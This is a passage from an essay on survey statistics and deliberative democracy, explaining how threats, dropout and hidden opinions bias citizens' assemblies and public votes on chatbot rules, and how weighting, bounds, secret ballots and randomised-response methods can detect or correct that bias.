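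For an assembly on AI, it would be hard even to choose which opinion question to use for balancing the panel. A panel with the right mix of people who are worried and unworried about AI could still be lopsided on immigration, and a quota for party support may not help much if, as the director of the Snohomish assembly said, opinions on AI do not follow party lines. Opinion is also the easiest trait to lie about, because an organiser can ask for proof of age or address but not of how worried someone is.

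It is safer to ask the question when people sign up but not use the answers in the draw. If members later leave, the organisers can check whether their opinions differed from those of the members who stayed, and choose replacements accordingly or correct the result statistically afterwards. Because the organisers would then hold the information that someone planning to intimidate the panel would most want, a list of named people and their opinions, it is especially important to keep names and answers apart.

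## Measuring and correcting the bias from selective dropout

Alternates chosen in advance can fill empty seats, but the refilled panel may still underrepresent the opinion that drew the threats. To measure this bias, organisers have to estimate what the missing people would have said. Survey statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because most of the people they contact never answer. Their methods work for online votes and surveys on AI with little change, but less well for assemblies, because a panel is small and its members are supposed to change their minds.

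Suppose a panel of 100 will vote on whether a chatbot should refuse to write jokes about religious minorities. Twenty members belong to such a minority, and 16 of them favour the rule. Thirty-six of the other 80 also favour it, so true support is 52%. Then threats appear online, and ten of the 20 minority members leave.

If the threats frighten members of the minority whatever they think of the rule, about eight supporters and two opponents leave. Support is then 44 out of 90, or 48.9%. If the threats frighten only those who favour the rule, all ten who leave are supporters, and support is 42 out of 90, or 46.7%. The rule loses its majority either way, but the bias is much harder to correct when only supporters leave.

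### How dropout shifts the result

Let y be 1 for a member who favours the rule and 0 for one who does not. Let R be 1 for a member who stays and 0 for one who leaves. The bias is then

average y of those who stay − average y of everyone = Cov(R, y) ÷ share who stay.

The covariance, Cov(R, y), measures how far staying and supporting the rule go together. It equals the average of R × y minus the product of the averages of R and y. The average opinion among those who stay is the average of R × y divided by the average of R. Subtracting the average of y gives the bias, which equals Cov(R, y) divided by the average of R. This identity holds whatever made people leave.

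When only supporters leave, 42 of the original 100 members both stay and favour the rule, so the covariance is 0.42 − 0.90 × 0.52 = −0.048. Dividing by 0.90 gives −0.053, the gap between 52% and 46.7%. When people leave regardless of their view, the covariance is −0.028 and the bias is 3.1 percentage points. If the ten who left had been typical of the whole panel, the covariance would have been zero and the result only slightly less precise.

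Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, use the same identity in another form:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion, N is the size of the population, n is the number who answer, and σ is the spread of opinion, about 0.5 when people are evenly split. For the panel of 100, the middle term is √(10/90), or one third, so a fairly strong correlation of −0.32 shifts the estimate by 5.3 points. For a survey of 1,000 people meant to represent 260 million American adults, the middle term is about 510, so a correlation of only 0.0002 shifts the estimate by 5 points. Making one side very slightly less willing to join an online survey can therefore bias the result as much as driving half a group out of an assembly.

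Bradley and colleagues tested this on COVID-19 vaccination, where official records gave the true figure. By May 2021 a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 answers a week, overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 answers per round was 14 points too high. Both surveys had weighted their results to match the population more closely. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post, was off by about 4 points. In April the 250,000 Facebook answers gave an estimate no more accurate than one from a true random sample of fewer than ten people. A developer that collects 250,000 votes on a chatbot's rules could get a result just as inaccurate.

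### Three kinds of missing answers

Some answers go missing for reasons unrelated to the opinion, such as a broken-down car. Organisers lose precision but have no bias to correct.

Known traits explain why other answers are missing. In the example, members of the minority leave more often than everyone else, but within the minority, supporters and opponents are equally likely to leave. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", which is confusing because the dropout here falls almost entirely on one group.

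Finally, dropout can depend on the opinion itself, even among people with the same known traits. Threats against people who favour a rule are an obvious cause. Statisticians call such dropout nonignorable, because a correction that ignores its link to opinion gives the wrong answer.

Most corrections assume that known traits explain who is missing. Sverchkov, in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, a paper from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, warns that this assumption is often invalid. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) finds abundant evidence that online samples can violate it. It concludes that some selection bias cannot be completely corrected without stronger assumptions or more knowledge of how people came to take part.

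The votes of those who stay can't show how much support the panel originally had. If a minority began with 16 members for the rule and 4 against, and ten supporters left, the organisers would see six for and four against. They would see the same result if the minority began at 12 to 8 and lost six supporters and four opponents. The panel's true support would be 52% in the first case and 48% in the second, and the organisers need evidence from outside the vote to tell which occurred.

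### What a response rate reveals

A high response or completion rate is weak evidence that any particular result is unbiased, though organisers like to publish it as a sign of quality. In 2008 Groves and Peytcheva compiled 959 estimates from 59 surveys for which the bias could be calculated, and found very little correlation between that bias and the response rate. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that spending more money and effort to reduce nonresponse won't reliably reduce bias. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found only limited bias in telephone polls that about 9% of people answered.

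This is because the questions in a survey have much the same response rate but different covariances in the identity. If the religious minority splits like everyone else on whether a county should label emails written by AI, losing ten of its members doesn't bias that result, but it badly biases the vote on jokes in the same session.

Later work suggests that response rates are somewhat more informative about bias. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, re-examined the same 59 surveys and found important differences in bias between whole surveys as well as between questions. They gave each survey a single score for its average bias, as the blog *response rates and responsive design* (2017) describes. This score followed the response rate more closely, although how closely depended on the averaging method. Raising response rates can therefore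 reduce bias on average across a survey. If an assembly votes on 50 proposals, a high completion rate is modest evidence that bias is low across the whole list, but much weaker evidence that it is low for the one proposal that attracted threats.

The overall response rate can also stay steady when fear keeps a minority from responding. In 2019 the US Census Bureau sent a trial census form to 480,000 homes and added a citizenship question to a random half of the forms. The overall response rate was half a percentage point lower for forms with the question, a difference that could easily have been chance. Earlier researchers had looked for larger effects in neighbourhoods with many immigrants and found little.

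Brown and Heggeness (2024), in *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, linked the same homes to government records that existed whether or not anyone responded. In households where someone paid taxes without being eligible for a Social Security number, often because of uncertain legal status, the citizenship question cut the response rate by 11%, or about three percentage points from a base of 27.5%. These households made up only 2.4% of the sample, so the drop lowered the national rate by less than a tenth of a point. Because the Bureau assigned the question at random, the comparison is strong evidence that the question itself deterred people from responding.

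Organisers of public input on AI should record participants' individual traits before any intimidation or dropout begins. Postcodes are a poor substitute because most people in a neighbourhood may have nothing to fear.

### How to notice selective dropout

The quickest check compares the number of departures from a group with the number that ordinary life would produce. If each of the 20 members of the minority has a 10% chance of leaving for ordinary reasons, the chance that at least ten leave is

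Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 20. This comes to about 7 in a million.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. The Snohomish County assembly lost 11 of its 40 members, or 27.5%, without any reported threats. At that rate, ten or more of the 20 would leave about once in 37 assemblies. Organisers also have to count the same kind of departure each time. Assos and colleagues describe concerns that some losses in their American data came from recruitment problems rather than people's general likelihood of dropping out. A baseline that counts both people who never got the joining instructions and people who quit halfway will be too high for the second half of an assembly.

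The calculation also assumes that people leave independently of one another, but a stomach bug could make ten people who share a minibus all drop out. The organisers can therefore conclude from a tiny probability that something unusual happened to this group, and someone has to find out what.

Small panels are bad at detecting smaller effects. Suppose threats double the risk of leaving from 10% to 20%. The organisers would need to see at least five departures among the 20 to meet the customary 5% significance threshold, and at the doubled risk they would see that many only 37% of the time. Testing all 23 groups that the American assemblies recorded would also produce about one false alarm on average. A sensible organiser would name in advance the groups most likely to face threats, and treat a non-significant result as only weak evidence that threats had no effect.

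Equal dropout rates don't rule out bias either, because different kinds of people may be leaving each group. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports a fuller check on 2,209 adults in Switzerland. After three years, 2.5% of the comparison group and 2.3% of the treated group had disappeared from the official register. The researchers also estimated how likely each person was to disappear, given traits recorded at the start, and found no sign that the treatment changed this pattern. An assembly of 40 is far too small for this test, but an online exercise with a thousand participants could use it, for instance to compare people who saw hostile statements with people who did not.

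Where people quit is also informative. In the census trial, online respondents were 54% more likely to abandon the form when it included the citizenship question. Among households with a member who paid taxes but had no Social Security number, 1.6% quit at that question, compared with 0.14% of households whose members were all white, non-Hispanic and born in the United States. A website for voting on AI rules can log the statement at which each person leaves, and a cluster of departures at a statement about immigration would be worth investigating.

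The answers members gave about the rule when they signed up are better still. Organisers should compare leavers with stayers within the minority, since its members favoured the rule more than others to begin with. When only supporters leave, all ten leavers had favoured the rule, compared with six of the ten who stayed. This is the most lopsided pattern possible in this panel, but it is only moderate evidence that members left because of their opinions. Because 16 of the 20 minority members were supporters, ten people who left at random would all be supporters about 4% of the time (8,008 of the 184,756 possible groups of ten).

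The comparison is much more reliable in a larger exercise. OpenAI, for instance, could check whether participants who did not return for its later study had ranked answers differently in the first round than those who returned.

The remaining evidence has to come from the people who left. Someone independent of the organisers, such as a guarantor, should ask them why they left and how they would have voted. Interviews can reveal a threat that a form recorded as "family reasons". They also reduce the number of unknown votes. If the interviewer reaches six of the ten and all six say they would have voted for the rule, only four votes remain unknown. However, the interviews may miss the people with the strongest reason to leave, because they may be too frightened to talk.

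### What weighting can repair

Weighting counts some answers more heavily to stand in for missing ones. With group weights, each of the ten remaining members of the minority counts as two people, because the group began with 20. If the other ten left regardless of their view, 80% of those who remain favour the rule, so weighting removes the bias and gives support of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 45% = 52%.

If only supporters left, 60% of the remaining minority favour the rule, and weighting gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48%. This removes a quarter of the bias. The rest remains because weighting restores the minority's share of the total but not its original split of 16 supporters to 4 opponents, which is now six to four.

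Real surveys have done about as badly. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, compared more than 30,000 online interviews with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. The samples came from companies whose respondents choose to join, much like the supplier Anthropic used. The average error before weighting was 8.4 percentage points. No weighting method brought it below 6 points, so even the best removed only about 30% of the error.

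The choice of traits used for weighting mattered more than the choice of statistical method. Adding political traits, such as party and voter registration, to the usual demographics cut the average error by 1.4 points, while elaborate methods never improved on the simplest one by more than 0.3. The samples were least accurate on questions about political engagement, where weighting on demographics cut the average error from 22.3 points to 19.4, and adding the political traits cut it to 10.6. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 improved accuracy by only 0.2 points. Organisers of a survey on AI should therefore ask participants how much they use chatbots and follow politics, and spend less effort on elaborate weighting methods.

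Weighting responses by the wrong traits can do harm when people drop out from fear. The Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to measure unemployment, lost 16.6% of its non-naturalised immigrant respondents between January and November 2025, compared with about 6% of everyone else. The St. Louis Fed's *What Is Affecting the CPS Data* (2025) attributes much of the difference to immigrants who were still in the country but had become wary of government surveys as immigration enforcement increased.

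The survey's weights match official totals for age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, but no official total exists for citizenship. When non-citizens stopped answering, the weighting shifted much of their share to citizens of the same age, sex and ethnicity. The native-born population over 15 appeared to grow by 3.8 million in ten months, against an official projection of about 1 million, even though fewer native-born people had answered. The immigrant population appeared to shrink by 1.86 million. The St. Louis Fed used job growth as a rough outside check and estimated the actual decline at between 123,000 and 627,000.

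Camarota and Zeigler (2025) disagreed. In *Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey*, written for the Center for Immigration Studies, an advocacy group, they argued that most of the fall was very likely real. After the survey adopted new weights, Camarota (2026), in *Immigrant Population Down, but Maybe Less than We Thought*, still found a substantial fall but acknowledged that it might be smaller than previously thought. It remains uncertain exactly how much of the fall came from people leaving the country and how much from people who stopped answering, because neither group appears in the survey.

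Cox and East (2026), in *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0*, avoided the population counts for this reason and studied only the immigrants who still answered. In areas where arrests had jumped, employment among those likely to be undocumented fell by 4%. Cox and East think the true effect may be larger, because the people most affected are plausibly the most likely to stop answering. A survey that asks only a panel's remaining members whether they felt safe would have the same flaw.

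Anthropic's exercise had a gap like the one in the population survey, because the researchers could not match the sample on race. If threats had driven out people of one race, the recruitment company could have replaced them with people of other races of the same age and income, and the sample would still have matched on everything the researchers could check.

Inverse probability weights extend the idea from a few groups to many traits at once. The organisers estimate each person's chance of staying, and count each person who stays as 1 divided by that chance, so someone with a 25% chance counts as four people. *Unit non-response*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that the weights remove bias only if the estimated chances are right, and that extreme weights make results unstable. As a remedy, it suggests grouping people with similar chances and using each group's average chance.

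Heavy weights reduce a sample's effective size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. With ten members counting double and 80 counting once, that is 100² ÷ 120, so the panel of 90 is worth about 83 equally weighted people. If 18 of the 20 had left, the last two would count as ten people each, and the panel of 82 would be worth only about 36. If all 20 had left, the panel would have no members of that group to weight.

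Sign-up answers can correct the estimate even when only supporters leave, because they let the organisers weight people by their original opinion. The organisers know that the minority began with 16 supporters and 4 opponents, and that 6 supporters and all 4 opponents remain. They count each remaining supporter as 16/6, or about 2.7 people, and each remaining opponent as one, which returns the estimate to 52%. This works only if those who left would have changed their minds during the assembly as often as those who stayed and began with the same view. It also requires the organisers to have asked about the right rule before anyone had proposed it, which will often be impossible. A broader question about speech and religion would correct part of the bias.

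Weights are routine in a survey, but a panel may object to them. Members join an assembly on the understanding that each has one vote, and they would reasonably complain if a colleague's vote counted 2.7 times because of what he wrote on a form two months earlier. It is better to let the actual vote stand and publish the weighted estimate beside it. A government that sees 46.7% support in the vote and 52% in the estimate knows that the threats may have caused the rule's rejection.

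### When opinion drives people out

Selection models are meant to estimate the link between opinion and dropout instead of assuming there is none. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, give each person two hidden scores, one for opinion and one for reluctance to answer. The correlation between the unexplained parts of the two scores is called ρ. Estimating ρ requires a sign of reluctance among people who did answer, and the paper uses their ratings of the interview on a seven-step scale. People who refused the interview count as one step beyond the worst rating. If opinions shift in one direction as ratings get worse, the model extends that trend to the people who refused.

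Lafférs and colleagues applied this method to about 3,000 respondents in the 2024 American National Election Study, assuming that 65% of the people approached had not answered. For satisfaction with life, ρ was 0.47, and the correction lowered the share in the two most satisfied categories from 57% to 35% and raised the share "not satisfied at all" from 2% to 15%. For views on the death penalty, ρ was close to zero and the correction hardly changed the results. The researchers could distinguish the correlation from zero for four of eight questions. Selection on opinion is therefore a problem for some questions and not others, even within one survey.

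Lafférs and colleagues stress that their estimates for life satisfaction are an illustration, not a new measurement. The model assumes that the two scores follow a joint bell curve, and that people who refused were like those who grumbled, only more reluctant. Intimidation often breaks the second assumption. A member who enjoys every session and speaks up a lot may be the one who receives a threatening phone call, and he goes from the keenest step on the scale to absent in an evening. A model based on grumblers would rely on the wrong people to estimate his views. Forty people are also far too few to estimate ρ, so the method is mainly useful for large surveys.

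Repeated requests offer another measure of reluctance. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) shows how to estimate the average answer of people who reply only because of an extra request, using surveys that contact the same people several times. If people who need three reminders favour a rule less than people who need only one reminder, those who never reply may favour it even less. An organiser can easily collect this information by recording which reminder each person answered.

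The organisers can avoid some of the modelling by commissioning a short anonymous survey of 200 other people from the religious minority. If 160 of them favour the rule, the organisers have good reason to use 80% for the group instead of the 60% observed in the panel after dropout, and the estimate returns to 52%. Because the group is a fifth of the panel, sampling error in the new survey adds only about one percentage point of uncertainty either way. However, the new respondents have not heard the experts, so organisers should compare their answers with the panel's answers at sign-up before using them to adjust a final vote.

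This works only if the new sample does not face the same threat. In the Current Population Survey, the extra loss of non-naturalised immigrants was much larger among households new to the survey than among those that had taken part before. People seem to need some experience of a survey before they trust it in a frightening year. An organiser who replaces frightened participants with newcomers may find the newcomers harder to persuade to take part.

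Persistent recruiters can reach people who would otherwise be missing. NORC, a research organisation that runs a large American survey panel, follows up with people who ignore its first invitations by sending letters by courier, offering larger payments and having interviewers visit. The follow-up raised the recruitment response rate almost sixfold, to 33.7%, and brought in 51.4% of the people who joined the panel between 2014 and 2017. It improved the representation of young adults, renters, Hispanics who mainly speak Spanish, and people who had not finished school. The letters and payments are also a good idea for people who have just received threats, but unannounced visits from strangers are not.

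Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption must be before the conclusion changes. When only supporters leave, 42 of the remaining 90 members favour the rule. If a share s of the ten missing members would have favoured it, support in the full panel is 42 + 10s per cent, so the rule has a majority only if s is above 80%. The organisers can compare this threshold with what they know about the ten. If nine of them supported the rule at sign-up and the six whom the organisers reached still do, a majority is likely. If the evidence suggests that s is near 60%, the rejection stands.

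Worst-case bounds require no assumptions about the missing people. Support is 42% if all ten would have voted against the rule and 52% if all ten would have voted for it. True support lies between these figures, provided that those who stayed voted as they really think. The range is always as wide as the share of people who are missing, here 10 points.

Bounds are therefore useful for dropout and nearly useless for recruitment. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an American election poll from May 2024. Of those who answered, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had answered, so the bounds on his support among everyone approached run from 0.7% to 99.4%. The Snohomish County proposal failed with 79% support when it needed 80%. If all 29 remaining members voted, counting the 11 missing members gives a range from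 57.5% to 85%, which includes the required 80%.

The repairs give quite different answers for the panel of 100.

| Repair | What has to be true | Members leave regardless of view | Only supporters leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Those who left resemble the rest of the panel | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| Group weights | Within each group, those who left resemble those who stayed | 52% | 48% |
| Weights on group and sign-up answer | Those who left resemble those who stayed in the same group with the same starting view | 52% | 52% |
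| Worst-case bounds | Nothing about those who left | 44% to 54% | 42% to 52% |

On a vote this close, the choice of correction method decides the winner, so organisers should publish their choice before the first session. Researchers already do this for experiments. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a plan for a study of how TikTok affects Americans' views of China, states in advance how the researchers will test for unequal dropout. If they find a difference significant at the 5% level, they will report reweighted results and bounds as appropriate. That threshold is reasonable for a large online sample, but a panel of 40 can lose enough people to reverse a decision without reaching it. An assembly should therefore publish its bounds whatever the test finds.

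### Arguments that nobody made

All of these repairs correct a count of opinions. In a survey, only the count needs correcting, because respondents never meet. Members of an assembly also try to persuade one another, and weighting can't recover what the missing members would have said.

Suppose the organisers seat the panel of 100 at random at tables of ten. If all 20 members of the minority are present, about one table in ten has none of them, and after ten of them leave, about three in ten do. At those tables, nobody can say from experience what it is like to be the subject of the jokes, and a facilitator reading out a summary is a poor substitute. Organisers can spread the remaining ten members across the tables, but each then has to speak for the minority alone, in the same week that someone threatened people like them.

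Losing the arguments of members who leave also makes the bounds unreliable. The range from 42% to 52% assumes that the 90 remaining members would have voted the same way if nobody had left. If the ten who left would have persuaded four no voters to vote yes, support in the undisturbed assembly would have been 56%, above the supposed maximum. They might equally have annoyed some people into voting no. Organisers can limit this loss only by acting before the discussion ends, for instance by letting members who leave send written or recorded arguments under a pseudonym and giving the other members time to answer them.

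## People who stay but hide their views

The bounds for the 100-member panel assumed that everyone who stayed voted honestly. Suppose instead that nobody leaves, and the panel votes on the rule about jokes by show of hands. If the ten frightened supporters vote with the other side, measured support falls from 52% to 42%, compared with 46.7% when they left. Hiding a view lowers measured support more than leaving does because it adds a no vote as well as removing a yes vote.

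Hiding views is also harder to notice than dropping out. If everyone stays, attendance is 100% and the panel still meets every quota. The organisers have no missing members to interview, and the usual corrections for missing data don't apply because no responses are missing.

### Why people hide what they think

The economist Timur Kuran gave the best-known account of this behaviour in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. He uses the term "preference falsification" for stating in public a view that differs from the one a person holds in private. Kuran argues that people decide what to say by weighing how much their words will change the outcome, how others will treat them, and how uncomfortable it is to say something they don't believe. In a large group, one person's words hardly change the outcome, so people mostly weigh others' disapproval against their own discomfort.

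People find disapproval easier to bear when others have spoken too, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before they will. Suppose all eight members at a table privately want a chatbot to correct false claims about immigrants. The first will say so even if nobody else does, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. All eight end up speaking. But suppose the second member is slightly more timid and waits for two others. Then only the first member speaks, and an observer sees one supporter and seven silent people, although all eight still privately agree.

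People may also be wrong about what others think. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) summarises a study by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), which found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how such mistakes can grow. She developed her theory of the "spiral of silence" in the 1970s from research on the 1965 West German election. People fear isolation, so they watch which opinions seem to be winning, and those who think they are losing go quiet. Their side then looks smaller than it is, which silences more of them. *Self-censorship and the 'spiral of silence'* (Gibson, 2025) adds that this happens only on issues where a determined minority can punish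 people for speaking. That minority's view can then look like the majority's.

### How strong the effect is

*The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. People who thought others shared their opinion were slightly more willing to express it, with a correlation of 0.10. If half the people think they are in the majority and half of all people speak up, this correlation means that 55% of those who think they are in the majority speak up, compared with 45% of the rest.

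The correlation rose to 0.34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives. On the same assumptions, that is 67% against 33%. By the third weekend assembly members know each other, and in a county assembly some may be neighbours, so 0.34 may be the better guide to a late session on a personal subject.

Many of these studies use questionnaires that ask people whether they would speak up in an imagined situation. Tamás Bodor, cited in Kalvas and Přibylová's *Experimental Test of the Spiral of Silence Theory*, objects that the answers are a poor measure of whether people do speak up. A single survey also can't show a spiral, because a spiral develops over time. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, therefore questioned people three times about unemployment, and found support for the idea that willingness to speak changes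 as the perceived climate of opinion changes.

Moving the discussion online doesn't reliably help. Matthes and colleagues found the effect no weaker online. *To Speak or Not to Speak* (Lin, Cao and Zhang, 2017) did find that Hong Kong students discussing the pro-democracy movement showed it only offline. But when Pew Research Center asked 1,801 Americans about Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance, 14% were unwilling to discuss them in person, and only 0.3% of that group were willing to post about them on social media.

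Americans have become much more reluctant to express their political views. *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind* (Gibson, 2025) compares national surveys from 1987 and 2022 that asked about five settings, such as talking to family or co-workers. The share of people who felt free to express their political views in all five fell from 72% to 23.5%, though the wording of the questions changed slightly. Some of the people who worried about speaking may have spoken anyway, so these figures don't measure how many hid their views.

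As with dropout, reluctance to speak biases a result only if one side is more reluctant than the other. Gibson found that self-censorship in 2022 was almost unrelated to party, so on a party-political question much of its effect might cancel out. But younger people held back more than older people, the reverse of the pattern among Black Americans in 1987. If younger and older adults want different things from chatbots, a discussion could understate what younger adults want even when they are proportionally represented.

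How much people hide their views also depends on the topic. For *Silence and Noise* (2026), Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues surveyed 390 American social media users and interviewed 20 of them. People who had larger audiences and felt less supported were more likely to stay silent, and those who did post often adjusted their views to suit the group. One participant, afraid of being called antisemitic, had posted milder opinions about Palestine instead of calling for a ceasefire. About 29% said they exaggerated their opinions, so public statements can also be stronger than people's real views. Participants saw technology as one of the less divisive topics. A panel might therefore talk frankly about whether a chatbot should admit uncertainty but much less frankly about what it should say on Gaza.

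### How a discussion group goes quiet

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people misreport a sensitive view only when four conditions all hold: they have someone in mind while answering, they think that person could learn or guess the answer, they think that person prefers a particular answer, and they expect to suffer for giving a different one. The argument is about surveys, but it also works well for a table of eight people, where a facilitator needs to remove only one of the conditions.

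The second is the easiest to remove. A facilitator can ask everyone to type a view before anyone speaks, then read the answers out in random order without names. This also deals with the problem of who goes first, because the timid second member in Kuran's model discovers at once that seven others agree. Without such a step, a confident first speaker shows everyone else which answer seems to be preferred. Observers add to the people a member has in mind, and minutes that attribute remarks let people who weren't in the room learn who said what. Keeping members' names from the public doesn't help much when the person they fear is at the same table.

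Studies of whether people hide their views are much rarer than studies of how much they talk. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) put 470 people into 94 groups of five and asked each group to decide how to share money its members would earn. They randomly varied the number of women and whether the group decided by majority or had to be unanimous. Under majority rule, a lone woman did 13% of the talking and each of the four men did about 22%, compared with an equal share of 20%.

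Under unanimity, the lone woman's share of the talking rose to about 18%, and the gap between her and the men was no longer statistically significant. Karpowitz and colleagues think this is because everyone has to listen to a member who can block the decision. But unanimity also helped a lone man, who took 29% of the talking while each of the four women took 18%, so it does not equalize speaking in every group. Snohomish County's 80% threshold, which let six of 29 members block a proposal, may have had some of the same effect.

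Speaking time affected how members saw each other. In Karpowitz and colleagues' model, a member whose share of the talking was ten percentage points larger received about 1.8 times as many votes for most influential member. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, traced part of the problem to interruptions. Outnumbered women under majority rule faced more hostile interruptions than supportive ones, and then both they and others saw them as less influential.

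The experiment also provides a modest test of the spiral of silence, and the results give the theory little support. Members who agreed with the majority beforehand did not speak significantly more than the rest. However, members may not have known what the majority thought, and nobody had threatened them. All the participants were white and non-Hispanic, so the results can't show how ethnic minorities would have fared.

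These groups had no moderator, and facilitation seems to matter. Ireland's Convention on the Constitution of 2012 to 2014 mixed randomly chosen citizens with politicians. According to *Women's voices in a deliberative assembly* (2021), women took part more than men in its facilitated small groups, whatever the topic or the number of women at the table. *CIG* (2026) measures how evenly people spoke in community discussions and in tightly moderated televised debates. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone speaks equally and approaches 1 when one person does all the talking. The coefficient was 0.42 in the community discussions and 0.21 in the debates. But invited debaters are not shy people, and the comparison rests on a few short segments.

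For online assemblies, *FairTalk* (2025) describes a video-call tool that predicts who wants to speak and shows this subtly on screen. Speaking time was more even with the tool. But a member who is afraid to speak may not want the tool to reveal that she was about to.

Equal speaking time is still a limited goal, because someone in a group of eight who speaks for an eighth of the time may spend it agreeing with people who frighten her.

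### Ballots and private surveys

A secret ballot removes the second of the four conditions for the vote itself and, unlike the survey methods below, adds no random error. It fails if the published results reveal individual votes, as a table's total would if all eight members voted yes, so organisers should publish only the whole panel's totals. Members voting by phone should do so in the room, because at home a relative or an employer could watch the screen.

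Private surveys before and after the discussion help separate persuasion from fear. Suppose 60% of a panel privately support a rule at the start, but only 40% raise their hands for it at the end. If private support at the end is also 40%, members have probably changed their minds. If it is still 60%, many are hiding their view. The comparison depends on members trusting the survey. It also doesn't show whether they changed their minds after a fair debate or one in which the best arguments for the rule went unspoken. A secret ballot has the same limitation, since it accurately records opinions that a one-sided discussion may have formed.

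### Methods that hide each person's answer

Survey researchers have designed questions for when people won't trust a promise of secrecy. The answers don't reveal what an individual thinks, even to the interviewer.

A 2011 vote in Mississippi provided an unusually good test of whether people hide their views in surveys. The ballot included an anti-abortion amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found 44% of likely voters opposed, but 57.6% voted no. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, later surveyed 2,655 people who had voted, according to state records. They chose 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly high, so they expected people there to hide their vote. In those counties, 65.3% had voted no. When asked directly, only 40% of those who gave a yes or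 no answer said they had voted no.

In a list experiment, people say how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. Half the sample heard four items, such as having discussed politics with family or paid union dues. The other half heard the same four plus having voted yes on the amendment. The first group averaged 1.54 items and the second 2.11. The difference of 0.56 implies that 56% voted yes and 44% no, an estimate barely better than the one from asking directly.

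Randomised response adds noise to each answer. People tossed a coin in private and answered "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted yes. About 68.5% said yes. The coin alone should make 50% say yes, so the estimated vote is 37% yes ((0.685 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5) and 63% no, very close to the actual result.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried an endorsement experiment. They asked people to rate the state's governor and reminded a random half that he had campaigned for the amendment. A lower rating in that half indicates opposition to the amendment. The table gives each method's average error across the counties. These errors come from a weighted statistical model, so they differ somewhat from the simple sums above.

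| Method | Error in the estimated "no" vote | People who gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 23.6 points too low | 19% |
| List experiment | 14.9 points too low | About 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 6.9 points too high | Under 1% |
| Randomised response | 4.0 points too high | 13% |

Randomised response did best, although some people probably didn't follow the instructions. When Rosenfeld and colleagues asked about an earlier practice toss, 65% of those who answered said heads. If the extra heads came from people who never tossed the coin, the estimate of the no vote falls to about 55%, which is ten points too low but still much closer than the direct question's estimate.

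Mississippi was an extreme case. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with 264 list experiments and found that the hidden bias was typically under 10 percentage points. It was close to zero for racial, religious and anti-gay prejudice, which surprised them. The clearest exception was support for authoritarian regimes, which people overstated by an average of 14 points, though the amount varied widely. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) cites recent evidence that preference falsification under such regimes may be more limited than researchers usually assume.

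These figures could be too low, because Blair and colleagues measured the bias as the gap between the list and direct-question estimates, usually without knowing the true answer. In Mississippi that gap was about 9 points, while the actual bias was nearly 24. Members of a panel under threat fear something worse than embarrassment, so the panel probably resembles the authoritarian cases more than an ordinary survey does.

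List experiments are also very imprecise. Blair and colleagues estimate that their results have about 14 times the variance of a direct question's, so matching the precision of a direct survey of 2,000 people would take 28,000. With 1,000 people, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct survey only if people hiding their views bias the direct result by more than 5.5 percentage points.

### Randomised response with a die

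A die works better than the coin in one respect. In the coin version nobody is ever told to say "no", so a "no" gives the person away. Suppose instead that 200 people each roll a die in private. On a 1 they must say "yes", on a 6 they must say "no", and on any other number they answer truthfully. If π is the share who really support a rule, the expected share of yes answers is

1/6 + (4/6) × π.

If 90 of the 200 say yes, that share is 0.45, and

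π = (0.45 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 0.425.

Estimated support is 42.5%. Nobody can prove what any individual thinks, because a respondent may have said "yes" only because they rolled a 1, or "no" only because they rolled a 6.

The die protects privacy but makes the estimate less precise. The estimate's variance is 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ (200 × (4/6)²), or about 0.0028. For a direct question with honest answers, it would be 0.425 × 0.575 ÷ 200, or about 0.0012. The variance with the die is about 2.3 times as large, so a survey using the die needs about 456 people to be as precise as a direct question to 200.

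The privacy is also incomplete. Someone who knows that 42.5% support the rule and hears a particular person say yes can infer a 79% chance that this person is a supporter (0.425 × 5/6 ÷ 0.45). That might be enough evidence for a police officer. Telling people to answer truthfully on fewer faces would protect them better but make the estimate less precise.

### Does secrecy weaken deliberation?

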